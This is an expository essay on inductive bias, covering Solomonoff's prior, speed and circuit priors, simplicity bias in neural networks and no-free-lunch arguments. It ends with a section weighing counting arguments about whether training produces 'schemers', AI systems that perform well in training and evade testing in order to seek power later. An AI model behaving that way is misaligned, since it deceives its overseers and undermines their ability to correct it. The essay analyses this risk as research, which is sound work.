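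We can try this on Laplace's rule, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), with *k* now counting the 1s. At first the rule gives 1 a probability of 1/2, and we choose 1 whenever there is a tie. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 2/3, so we choose 0. That brings the probability back to 1/2, and we choose 1 again. The result is 101010…, an easy pattern to spot, but Laplace's rule never learns it.

Solomonoff's method escapes this argument only because it isn't computable. A computer can approach M(*x*) from below by running more programs for longer. But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and an estimate of that ratio can move up or down, so we never know how close the estimate is. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, since any method we can carry out must fail on some computable pattern.

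The usual way to make the prior computable is to limit the length and running time of the programs. According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Neth argued in 2023 that this creates a dilemma for supporters of Solomonoff's method. They answer the objection about the choice of machine by appealing to long-run convergence, and the objection about computability by appealing to approximations. But two computable approximations may not converge.

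The alternating sequence shows why. Suppose a second learner gives half its prior to Laplace's rule and half to strict alternation. After ten alternating bits, it is more than 99.9% sure of the eleventh. A learner that uses Laplace's rule alone still gives that bit a probability of 1/2, and the two will disagree forever. Nobody would propose either learner as an approximation, but any two computable priors can differ in this way about which patterns they rule out.

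### Charging for time and hardware

Solomonoff's prior gives a short program its full weight even if the program would take longer than the age of the universe to print anything. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, introduced in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, starts from the postulate that the total probability of everything we can't compute within time *t* should be inversely proportional to *t*. *The New AI* describes the speed prior as relying on the fastest description of an object instead of the shortest.

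The speed prior is defined by running all programs in phases. In phase *i*, which has weight 2^(−*i*), a program of *L* bits gets 2^(*i* − *L*) steps. A program that needs *t* steps therefore first finishes in phase *L* + log₂ *t*. Its weight within each phase is 2^(−*L*), so it contributes about 2^(−2*L*)/*t* in total. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) relates this prior to Levin complexity, which is the smallest value of *L* + log₂ *t* for any program that produces the object. Replacing *L* with *L* + log₂ *t* in the weight 2^(−*L*) gives a program the weight 2^(−*L*)/*t*.

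Suppose program A has 100 bits and takes 2^40 steps (about a trillion), while program B has 120 bits and takes 2^10 steps (about a thousand).

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2^−100 | 2^−120 | A, by 2^20 |
| Length plus log of time | 2^−140 | 2^−130 | B, by 2^10 |
| Speed prior (approximate) | 2^−240 | 2^−250 | A, by 2^10 |

The speed prior penalises slow programs but also penalises length twice as heavily, so in this case it agrees with the prior that ignores time. The more probable program therefore depends on how heavily we penalise time, as well as on whether we do. It can also depend on the machine, since a task that takes a thousand steps on one may take a million on another.

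Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that a variant of the speed prior can learn to predict data from any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. Computing the variant takes doubly exponential time. Because it is computable, Putnam's construction also applies to it.

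With small enough limits, we can run every program. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this for a programming language with five instructions, and compares language models with the resulting predictions. Some of its tests weight programs by length alone, and others also penalise running time.

We can also measure a rule by the size of a circuit that computes it. A circuit consists of gates that each combine two bits into one, and each gate operates once. A program can repeat an instruction a million times with almost no increase in length, but a circuit needs a million copies of the gates that carry out that instruction.

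The parity function, which checks whether the number of 1s in its input is odd, has a substantial prior when we count programs but a tiny one when we count circuits described gate by gate. For 100 inputs, a circuit of two-input gates needs 99 gates, and describing each by its type and two sources takes about 1,900 bits in total. For a million inputs, the description takes about 46 million bits, whereas a program with a loop hardly grows at all.

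Parity is also extremely rare in the wide random networks that De Palma and colleagues studied. For parity, random networks are clearly unlike Solomonoff's prior and closer to a circuit prior. This makes sense because an ordinary network without loops, like a circuit, performs a fixed number of operations on each input.

### Are networks like program priors?

The best-known evidence of a connection comes from Valle Pérez and colleagues, who found that random networks favour functions whose outputs the Lempel-Ziv algorithm compresses well. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but sees little use in treating it as evidence that this bias approximates Solomonoff's prior. Lempel-Ziv captures one kind of simplicity, and we still have to ask which data it suits.

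Sterkenburg has the same objection to broader claims, such as the proposal in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, approximate Solomonoff's method. For any computable prediction method, we can design a universal machine and restrict its programs so that the method counts as such an approximation. We therefore have to specify a machine and a measure of closeness before we can test this proposal.

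Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a precise connection for transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. It concerns the smallest weights with which such a network can compute a function. If the function's shortest program has *K* bits, the minimum total size of the weights, in suitable units, approaches

*K* / log₂ *K*

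as *K* grows. The total is roughly the number of nonzero weights. A single weight can store only a few bits in its value, but its position in a large network carries about log₂ *N* more if there are *N* nonzero weights. *N* weights can therefore encode a program of about *N* log₂ *N* bits. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights.

This could help explain why weight decay, which keeps weights small, often improves generalisation. But the theorem describes the smallest network that computes a function, which training may not find, and it doesn't give the volume the function occupies in weight space. Musat's preliminary investigation suggests that the posterior over weights, under common priors such as a bell curve, is unlikely to resemble the posterior from Solomonoff's prior. Musat also cites a result by Jacot that relates the size of a network's weights to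 circuit size, but Ebtekar and colleagues caution that we don't yet know whether practical training minimises the measure of size in that result.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect Solomonoff's prior to all the weight settings of a model at once. They construct a program that draws a model's weights roughly at first, makes them more precise as it goes along, and prints data sampled from the model. The probability that it prints a given set of data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability under the model's own prior, however much data there is. Since this program is one of those that contribute to Solomonoff's prior, they get

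−log M(data) ≤ *nL*ₙ + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a bounded term,

where *L*ₙ is the training error at the best weights, and λ and *m* are the learning coefficient and multiplicity from singular learning theory. The bounded term includes the length of the model's description.

The inequality only limits how much worse Solomonoff's method can do than a Bayesian learner that uses the network; other programs might predict the same data far better. It is also not evidence that the network itself favours short programs. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses related ideas to bound the errors of Bayesian learning over network weights, even when new inputs come from a different distribution.

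Grau-Moya and colleagues instead tried to teach networks Solomonoff's method. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time without seeing the program. A network that predicted such data perfectly would match a version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on program length and running time.

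Larger networks predicted better, and all the networks beat a rough benchmark calculated from the programs. Errors increased with the length of the program that generated the data. The transformers did slightly better than chance on some unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but they failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. In a separate experiment with a simpler kind of data, whose ideal Bayesian predictions can be computed, the largest transformer matched those predictions almost exactly.

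These experiments show that networks can learn to predict as if they had a program prior when the training data come from one, but not that they had such a prior before training. Ebtekar and colleagues add that the data can't fully explain the result, because even data from Solomonoff's prior don't determine the outputs for unseen sequences. The networks must also have had some useful bias of their own.

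A network that comes close to Solomonoff's method on average can still be far from it on sources of data with low prior weight. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total loss, averaged over data drawn from the prior, is at most η bits above the ideal. Its extra error, averaged in the same way, is also of order η, but can be as large as order η/*w* on a particular source with prior weight *w*.

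Suppose the ideal predictor assigns an opening sequence a probability of only 2^−30, about one in a billion. Suppose also that the network predicts perfectly except after this opening, where it guesses blindly for the next ten million bits. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss, so training would do little to correct it. Yet anyone whose data begin this way gets ten million useless predictions. Li and Teng suggest adding training data from tasks that are rare but important. If this raised the opening's probability in training to 2^−10, the same 0.01 bits would allow only about ten blind guesses.

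## What could justify choosing one measure over another?

If we knew exactly how often a training procedure ends at each function, we could describe the distribution it produces. We could still ask the normative question of why predictions from that distribution should suit the world.

Suppose that training the single unit with 27 weight settings ends at "always 0" 12 times out of 13, just as random draws do. Whether that is a good bias depends on whether the true function is "always 0" or AND. More careful experiments on the training procedure could refine the figure of 12/13, but they can't establish which function is true.

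The comparisons between trained networks and random draws all concern the descriptive question. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about the finding by Mingard, Rees and colleagues that random networks favour compressible functions. Identifying a network's bias is only a starting point, because we still need to know which kinds of data the bias suits. Good results on test images are evidence that it suits those images, but concluding that it also suits new problems requires another induction.

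### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

On the subjective Bayesian view, a prior expresses assumptions that have no absolute justification, and only the step from the prior and the data to a conclusion can be justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe two versions of this view in machine learning. In the first, the prior expresses a person's real beliefs, and by those beliefs no other method has a lower expected error. The second is more pragmatic, and most practitioners follow it. They assume only that the true distribution is among those the prior covers, and they choose the weights partly for convenience. Under weak conditions, they can choose weights that make the posterior converge on the true distribution, whichever of those it is.

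Sterkenburg and Grünwald extend the idea to methods that don't use a prior. Besides the data, many standard algorithms need an input that Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model. The model represents the user's assumptions, for example as a list of candidate functions. We can then reasonably require the algorithm to do about as well as the best candidate on the list.

Cross-validation shows what such a guarantee is worth. Suppose we test *M* candidates on *n* fresh examples, drawn independently from one source. The chance that any candidate's measured error differs from its true error by more than ε is at most

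2*M* × *e*^(−2*n*ε²).

With 1,000 candidates and 2,442 examples, we can be 99% sure that every candidate's measured error is within 5 percentage points of its true error. The candidate with the lowest measured error is then at most 10 points worse than the best one. Wolpert's scientist, who picks the candidate with the highest measured error, gets one within 10 points of the worst.

This holds for any source and any 1,000 candidates, so we have a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite. It doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem, because if we weight all functions equally and the possible inputs greatly outnumber the examples, nearly every candidate has an error close to 50%, and it hardly matters which one we pick.

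A guarantee of this kind can't make up for a bad list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use an argument from the philosopher Elliott Sober to answer the objection that we therefore need a general assumption that the world is suited to learning, and that Hume showed we can't justify one. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is everyone's mother.

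On this local view, a researcher defends the assumptions of a particular study. Each assumption may rest on a further induction with its own assumptions, so the demand for justification can go on without end. Another philosopher, Samir Okasha, finds this regress less troubling than Hume's circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that settles the matter, but they value the local view because it is closer to how people question assumptions in real research.

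### Learning which assumptions work

Engineers keep the network designs that have worked and drop the others, so past success may give some justification for the bias they ended up with. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that it can't be the ultimate justification, because learning from past problems is itself a learning problem.

Suppose we will face *N* problems, each with *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs. To be generous, suppose we have learned the entire correct function for each of the first *m*. The next problem could have any of *k*^*n* functions, and so could each one after it, so the number of ways the series could continue is

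*k*^(*n*(*N* − *m*)).

Whichever function we specify for the next problem, *k*^(*n*(*N* − *m* − 1)) continuations remain, so the past problems favour no function over another. To prove this, we number the functions and treat the whole series as a single function from problem numbers to function numbers. The earlier counting proof then applies without change.

For two-input tables, *k*^*n* is 16. If every possible series of tables has equal weight, the probability that "always 0" is correct for the next table is 1/16, even if it was correct for the last million. Someone who instead gives equal weight to every frequency of "always 0", as in Laplace's rule, will learn from the record. But they need that weighting before they can do so, and if they took it from still earlier experience, the same theorem applies to that experience.

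Evolution looks like a counterexample, since it produced good learners from ancestors that presumably knew very little. Ebtekar and colleagues test this with a toy model, using their functions on the numbers 0 to 18. Every creature in an infinite population computes some function. Each day has one input, *x*, and only creatures that output *x* survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. The survival rate on day four, with a new input, depends on the starting population. In the table, *f*₂ is the earlier cubic function, which gives the right output only for 4, 8 and 11.

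| Starting population | Survival rate on day four |
|---|---|
| All functions equally common | 5.3% |
| 1% compute *f*(*x*) = *x*, the rest are random | 98.7% |
| 1% compute *f*₂, the rest are random | 0.07% |

Selection here works exactly like removing functions that disagree with the data, and the starting population acts as the prior. If all functions start out equally common, the survivors do no better than chance (1 in 19) after three days of selection. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution had a helpful bias from the start, because molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones.

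### Simple classes and simple functions

Many researchers justify a network's bias by calling it a form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. Classical learning theory gives a reason to prefer simple classes of functions, but recent explanations of deep learning appeal to the simplicity of individual functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions.

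The classical theory measures the capacity of a class, or how flexibly its functions can fit arbitrary labels. With two labels, the usual measure is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. The classical guarantee that training error will be close to true error, whatever the source of the data, requires finite capacity.

Sterkenburg and colleagues draw two rules from this. A learner who wants the guarantee should use a class with low capacity, or divide a large class into subclasses of increasing capacity and accept a somewhat worse fit to get a function from a lower-capacity subclass. Neither rule assumes that the world is simple. If the class is too simple for the data, the training error will be high, and the learner will see that the class was a bad choice.

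The functions in a low-capacity class don't have to be simple. Take the class that contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and reverse each function's output for every input with an odd number of 1s. The class now contains parity and its opposite, but its capacity is the same. Ebtekar and colleagues give the general result that reversing the outputs of a whole class according to any fixed pattern leaves its capacity unchanged. A class can also look simple and have infinite capacity. The curves sin(α*x*) have one adjustable number, α, but if we label points by the sign of the curve, there is no limit to how many points they can label in every possible way.

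The classical guarantees don't cover networks that fit their training data perfectly. Their capacity is too high, since they can even fit random labels. The problem is especially clear when labels are noisy. If 10% of all labels are wrong, a network that fits every training label has zero training error but at least 10% error on new labels with the same noise, and collecting more data can't bring that gap below 10 points.

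According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the newer explanations identify a preference among the functions that fit the data, describe it as a preference for simplicity, and assume that simplicity helps generalisation. The preference itself can sometimes be proved. For example, in linear regression with more weights than examples, SGD that starts from zero finds the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

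The last step is the weak one. It also matters for explaining double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as models grow, rises near the size at which they can just fit the data, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin, who helped popularise the pattern, explains the second fall by pointing out that a larger class of functions can include smoother ones that fit the data. This explanation works only if smoother functions predict better. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the name "simplicity" disguises this assumption as a familiar rule of method.

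The name is especially unreliable because any prior is a preference for simplicity in some code. Suppose a prior for the two-input table gives AND a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest equally among the other 15 functions. A code that gives more probable functions shorter codewords can use one bit for AND and five bits for each of the others. In this code AND is the simplest function, and "always 0" is no simpler than the other 14.

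### Soft preferences and structured data

Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) defends the kind of explanation that Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise. Wilson argues that a learner does not need a restriction bias, which excludes some functions entirely. It can instead have a soft bias, which allows all functions but favours some over others. A flexible class with a soft preference for simple functions can reproduce double descent and predict well while fitting noisy data, even in linear models.

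Polynomials show how a soft bias works. Let

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² + *w*₃*x*³ + …,

with as many terms as we like. Among the polynomials that fit the data, we choose the one with the smallest penalty,

100*w*₁² + 100²*w*₂² + 100³*w*₃² + ….

If the only data point is *f*(1) = 1, the solution has *w*₁ = 0.99, *w*₂ = 0.0099, and even smaller weights after that, so it is nearly the straight line *f*(*x*) = *x*. If we add the point *f*(2) = 4, the solution becomes close to *x*² and gives about 9.2 at *x* = 3. Higher terms are available in both cases, but they get substantial weight only when the data require it.

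Micah Goldblum, Wilson and two colleagues argued in 2024 that real datasets and neural networks share a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. A single type of model can therefore generalise across many subjects and dataset sizes, despite the no-free-lunch theorems.

Wilson also appeals to PAC-Bayes bounds and to a related bound for individual functions. Suppose we fix a code before seeing the data, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and let *K*(*f*) be the length of the codeword for *f* in bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

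true error ≤ training error + √((*K*(*f*) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)).

If a function with a 1,000-bit codeword fits 100,000 examples perfectly, we can be 99% sure that its true error is below 6%.

This bound gives the same assurance about any function to which we had assigned a 1,000-bit codeword, however strange the function, so it is not the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues couldn't find, although it looks similar. The bound works because few functions can have short codewords, which makes it another result about small classes. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe Wilson's version as essentially the classical trade-off between fit and capacity, with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity.

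The bound leaves the choice of penalty open. In the polynomial example, suppose we apply the same penalty to the coefficients of *f*(*x*) − 5 sin(π*x*) instead of those of *f*(*x*). Because sin(π*x*) is zero at whole numbers, the new solution fits the same data just as well. But with the single data point *f*(1) = 1, the prediction at *x* = 1/2 jumps from about 0.5 to about 5.5. Ebtekar and colleagues show that adding a fixed function to every member of a class doesn't change a standard measure of the class's flexibility, so the theory of capacity gives no reason to prefer the first penalty to the second.

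Both sides can accept this mathematics, and both accept that success depends on the data, but they disagree about what remains to be explained. Wilson and Goldblum think networks' generalisation is sufficiently explained by two facts: real data have structure that simple functions can capture, and networks prefer such functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues ask why the structure of the data should match simplicity in this particular code. Ebtekar and colleagues ask the same question, and add that answering it by pointing to past datasets leads back to the theorem about learning from past problems.

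Sterkenburg and colleagues also say that bounds like Wilson's depend on an assumption about the learning problem, because they are tight only when functions with short codewords fit the data. This seems overstated as an objection to using the bounds, since we can measure the codeword's length and the training error after training. If a function with a short codeword fits, we can trust its predictions on new data from the same source without knowing why such a function existed. The objection is much stronger against treating the bound as an explanation, because the bound doesn't explain why such a function existed or show whether there will be one for the next problem.

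Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to fill the gap. The first is to hold that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes that we have to accept without proof, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that success is what we wanted to explain.

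The second way to justify a measure is to look at how people make datasets. Someone chose ten classes for CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks, and collected photographs that each clearly belong to one of them. Decisions like these can unintentionally leave simple patterns in the data. This explains less about language models, since people wrote most of the text on the internet for purposes other than making datasets.

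The third approach is to study one kind of data at a time instead of seeking a general answer. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have particular statistical regularities, including power laws, which deep networks are well suited to exploit. In a 2025 follow-up to *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues argued that the bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. This approach is the most promising of the three because experiments can refute its claims and we can use it to predict where a bias will fail. However, we learn little about one kind of data from success with another.

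### Choosing among the methods we could use

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that we can't prove the world has any particular structure. They ask instead whether we could have used a method that predicts better. We can't use most of the predictors that exist mathematically. For example, we could easily use "always predict 1" or a good published program, but not a program that contains next year's football results. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they propose a bias towards methods accessible to us.

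Ebtekar and colleagues measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest text that leads to it from the information we already have. To give someone *Hamlet*, we could send the whole play, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or just the title if the person knows where to find a copy. Each message is shorter than the last because it relies more on what the recipient already has, which they call the information vantage point.

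To make this precise, let *q* be all the information we have, and let M^*q*(*x*) be Solomonoff's prior for a machine that can consult *q* while it runs. The data are a string *x*, and a predictor's loss *L* is log₂ of 1 over the probability it gives to *x*. A predictor loses one bit when something happens to which it gave a probability of 1/2, and three bits when the probability was 1/8. For any rival predictor μ with code *p*,

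*L*(M^*q*, *x*) − *L*(μ, *x*) ≤ I^*q*(*p* : *x*) + *c*.

The left side is the regret, or how much more M^*q* loses than the rival. On the right, I^*q*(*p* : *x*) is the number of bits by which our loss would fall if we could also consult *p*, the rival's code. The constant *c* depends only on the reference machine.

To prove this, suppose we could consult both *p* and *q*. A short program could then run the rival's code, so our prior would give *x* at least 2^−*c* times the rival's probability, and we would lose at most *c* bits more than the rival. Without *p*, we lose a further I^*q*(*p* : *x*) bits, by definition.

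Suppose *x* consists of 1,000 random bits from next year's lottery draws. A rival predictor whose code contains those bits has no loss, while M^*q* loses about 1,000 bits. But the rival's code contains about 1,000 bits of information about *x* that we don't have, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove that we can't produce such code. If we write an *r*-bit program to produce a predictor, perhaps using random numbers, the predictor's code will contain on average at most about *r* bits of new information about the data. The chance of exceeding that falls by a factor of about a thousand for every ten extra bits.

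The theorem applies only when predictors give probabilities and we score them by this kind of loss. If they must predict 0 or 1 and we count mistakes, Putnam's construction gives, for any predictor, a sequence on which all its predictions are wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time on that sequence, and both are as accessible as a method could be.

The other limitation is that M^*q*, like Solomonoff's original prior, cannot be computed, so it isn't accessible by its own standard. Ebtekar and colleagues present it as an ideal for learners with unlimited computing power.

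The argument only partly answers the charge that every prior is arbitrary. It removes some of the dependence on a programming language, because *q* contains all the languages we know, and a program in any of them needs only a few extra bits to specify its language. But we still need a reference machine to read *q*. The earlier machine V, which gives the grue hypothesis half of its prior, satisfies the same theorem with a slightly larger constant, and adding ordinary languages to *q* doesn't reduce that half. If emeralds are still green in 2050, someone who uses V will lose about 20 bits, which the theorem allows because it limits only the total loss.

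Ebtekar and colleagues reply that people can agree on a common reference machine, one that physics makes readily available and that keeps the constants small. Nobody has a machine like V. This is a better answer than appealing to simplicity in the abstract, because what information and machinery someone has is partly a matter of fact. But there is still an arbitrary choice, now in how to describe the learner's situation rather than in which code to use, and our reasons for describing it with an ordinary machine come from experience in which ordinary languages were useful. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic rival would have a much lower total loss than M^*q*, which could be true even if M^*q* and every realistic rival predicted badly.

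## What do counting arguments show about AI systems that scheme?

A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses a narrower definition, in which the system understands how its developers are training it and performs well to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. Testing might not reveal a schemer, because a schemer would also behave well on any test it recognised. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system somewhat more capable than humans and trained with the standard methods of 2023. A substantial part of that estimate comes from a counting argument.

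### Carlsmith's two arguments

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during each training episode. An episode is roughly the period over which training pushes the system to do well. A system could earn a high reward because it wants gold coins, because it wants round gold objects and has only encountered coins, or because it wants the reward itself. These are all fairly specific goals. But a system could also want as many paperclips as possible over all of time, and collect the coins because doing well in training will help it make paperclips later. The same reasoning applies if it wants staples or happiness instead.

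1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, as long as scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that earn a high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

When the argument moves directly from step 3 to step 4, Carlsmith calls it the strict counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it. The strict version counts individual systems with different goals, and it works only if training is about equally likely to produce any of them. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of possible goals seems infinite and so needs a measure instead of a count, but doesn't specify one.

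He also explains why the numbers might not matter. If we don't know whether Bob prefers Chinese or Mexican food, it's unclear how much we learn from hearing that his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, because he may have chosen the cuisine first. Training might similarly favour or disfavour schemers as a class.

Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. The argument is that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a system to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so unless we have a good reason to think training will avoid schemers, we should take the possibility seriously. It relies on a count of "ways" without defining them, and Carlsmith calls it unprincipled and informal.

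In a later reply to critics, he gave Bob's city 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Weighting the restaurants equally gives a 91% chance that Bob ate Chinese food, and weighting the cuisines equally gives 33%. Someone who puts half their trust in each weighting gets 62%. However many more Chinese restaurants open, this last figure can't rise above 67%. The number of schemers would likewise matter only up to a limit, which depends on how much we trust the weighting that counts them one by one.

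Carlsmith also considers how training could find a non-schemer even if schemer-like goals far outnumber the others. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps could be enough to find a non-schemer, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But each step would have to halve the schemer-like goals while keeping the others, since halving both leaves the ratio unchanged. The example therefore assumes that schemers have some disadvantage, such as performing slightly worse because they use some of their computation for plotting.

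### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of this argument. By the same reasoning, we should expect neural networks to overfit, because far more functions overfit than generalise. The addition network shows that this expectation is wrong. We can also count these functions exactly, whereas nobody has counted the schemers, so the parody's premises are more secure than Carlsmith's.

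Belrose and Pope conclude that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference. They make the same objection to the hazy version, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. Without these arguments, they see little reason to expect scheming and put its probability at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith replied that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had evidence about deep learning. If Bob went golfing last week in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, that shows he likes golf, but it hardly changes what we should expect him to eat for dinner. Carlsmith thinks we similarly need a reason to think that whatever prevents overfitting would also prevent scheming.

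The analogy probably understates the connection, because overfitting and scheming both concern how the same kind of training generalises beyond its data. If counting functions gave badly wrong predictions in one case, we should trust it less in the other. But high test accuracy is direct evidence against overfitting and not against scheming, because an overfitted network does badly on new examples from the same source as its training data, while a schemer would do well on them. The parody is strong evidence that step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, but much weaker evidence that schemers are unlikely.

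Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right things to count. On Huemer's view, indifference could apply to goals only if goals explained behaviour. Belrose and Pope argue that behaviour comes first, and that a goal is usually a convenient description of it. They imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it searches through enough plans, it may choose one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. The system has an explicit objective but doesn't plot against the hospital to achieve it.

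Carlsmith accepts that scheming would be a stranger hypothesis if systems had goals only in this loose sense. But he points out that people often represent a goal explicitly and act on it, as when someone books a flight because they want to go to New York. An AI system that planned this way could have goals in a strong enough sense to scheme.

### Functions or algorithms?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had presented a counting argument for scheming in earlier talks, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He wrote that counts over functions "aren't generally well-defined", and that the argument shouldn't use them even if they were. He argued that we should instead count algorithms, the procedures that compute the functions. Many more algorithms compute a simple function than a complex one, so counting them can predict that networks will generalise. The parody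 then fails, but an argument for scheming might still work.

Belrose and Pope had written that SGD isn't doing anything like sampling uniformly from the functions a network can represent that fit the training data. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that this claim can be formalised. Turner wrote down the set of functions that give every training input its correct label, and proposed using the network's weights to specify them.

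Each of them is right about a different claim. Defining a set of functions doesn't put a measure on it, and the usual infinite-dimensional spaces of functions have no useful uniform measure. But a network on a real computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits, so it can compute only finitely many functions, and we can count each of them equally. Belrose and Pope's claim makes sense for such a network, and the evidence supports it.

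Hubinger and Turner agree that an argument about training shouldn't treat every function as equally likely. Belrose went further and rejected indifference over anything, including a network's weights. She said the correct measure on weights is the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn, not ordinary volume, and she wouldn't call an argument based on it a counting argument. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects what someone has to prove. Once we have chosen a distribution, "there are more schemers" becomes a factual claim about how much probability that distribution assigns to them.

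### Has anyone shown that there are more schemers?

Neither Carlsmith's report nor the discussion that followed contains such a result for network weights. Hubinger was open in principle to counting weight settings, but said we don't understand them well enough to do it effectively. Belrose challenged him to build an argument from the Gaussian processes that describe very wide networks. Hubinger welcomed the approach but warned that it is hard to connect low-level mathematics to high-level properties like deception.

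An intuitive count of goals cannot replace a probability measure over network weights. In one talk, Hubinger said that there is essentially only one way for a system to share our goals exactly, but a huge number of ways to behave well for the sake of some other goal. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher sympathetic to parts of the argument, pointed out that the first claim is false for network weights, because many settings of the weights give equivalent networks. To compare the two kinds of system, we would need the total probability of the settings that produce each.

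Greenblatt offered a more specific version. A capable network probably makes many predictions about the distant future, but it needs to compute something that closely tracks its reward only once. If its goal comes from a random weighted sum of its internal signals, that sum is much more likely to depend mostly on long-term outcomes than to match the reward almost perfectly. This version comes closer to stating a measure, but only over possible goals within a network whose other abilities we take for granted. It also assumes, as Greenblatt acknowledged, that the network has a separate place for a goal. We would still need evidence that training sets the goal in roughly this way.

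The evidence against scheming is also indirect. Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could escape. They add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of reasoning. But useful systems must also respond to small cues, such as the word "not" in an instruction. Carlsmith points out that a schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, so a bias towards consistency might not make scheming less likely.

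*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a more cautious argument that doesn't rely on counting. Several goals can be consistent with the rewards in training, and the system's inductive biases determine which of them generalise. Undesirable long-term goals could emerge in this way, which the paper treats as the most uncertain of the factors that could lead to scheming.

### When counting and simplicity agree

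Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same calculation. A program might contain the words "the goal is", followed by a space for the goal. There are far more ways to fill the space with something else than with "helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is" makes a shorter program than "the goal is helpfulness". A program that stops after "the goal is" can take its goal from whatever bits come next in the computer's memory.

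Suppose the general machinery takes *c* bits and the intended goal takes another *h* bits. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, all the programs with this machinery, whatever their goal, have a total weight of 2^−*c*, and the program with the intended goal has a weight of 2^−(*c* + *h*). The ratio is 2^*h*, which is also the number of ways to fill *h* bits. So Byrnes is right that the two arguments can coincide.

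The memorisers in the earlier puzzle also had many free bits, but the straight line still outweighed them because they had to store the data. Byrnes replies that a schemer doesn't need to store the data. A system that wants paperclips can work out the correct answer to each training problem as it comes up, because giving correct answers serves its plan. Almost any goal is then compatible with the data, however many examples we add.

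But a schemer may need other extra instructions, because it has to work out that good performance will help it later and check whether it is safe to stop pretending. If these instructions take *s* bits, the schemers' total weight is 2^−(*c* + *s*), and the schemers outweigh the intended system only if *s* is less than *h*.

Carlsmith gives a rough figure we can use for *h*. If a system has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, it can pick out any one with 50 bits. If scheming takes 20 extra bits, the schemers outweigh the intended system by a factor of about a billion, but if it takes 80 extra bits, the intended system outweighs them by the same factor. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the argument doesn't yet favour either side.

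Byrnes would expect *s* to be small, because the dispute is about powerful systems that can already plan and deceive. This answers the objection that such abilities are themselves complicated, but leaves open how many further instructions a system needs to apply those abilities to its own training.

How much a simpler goal matters depends on why simplicity affects training. Carlsmith thinks the benefit is probably negligible, because saving 50 weights would free only one twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight network. This is a good reason to doubt that simpler goals free up enough of the network to improve its performance. But if training samples systems in proportion to a prior like the one above, a 50-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 10^15.

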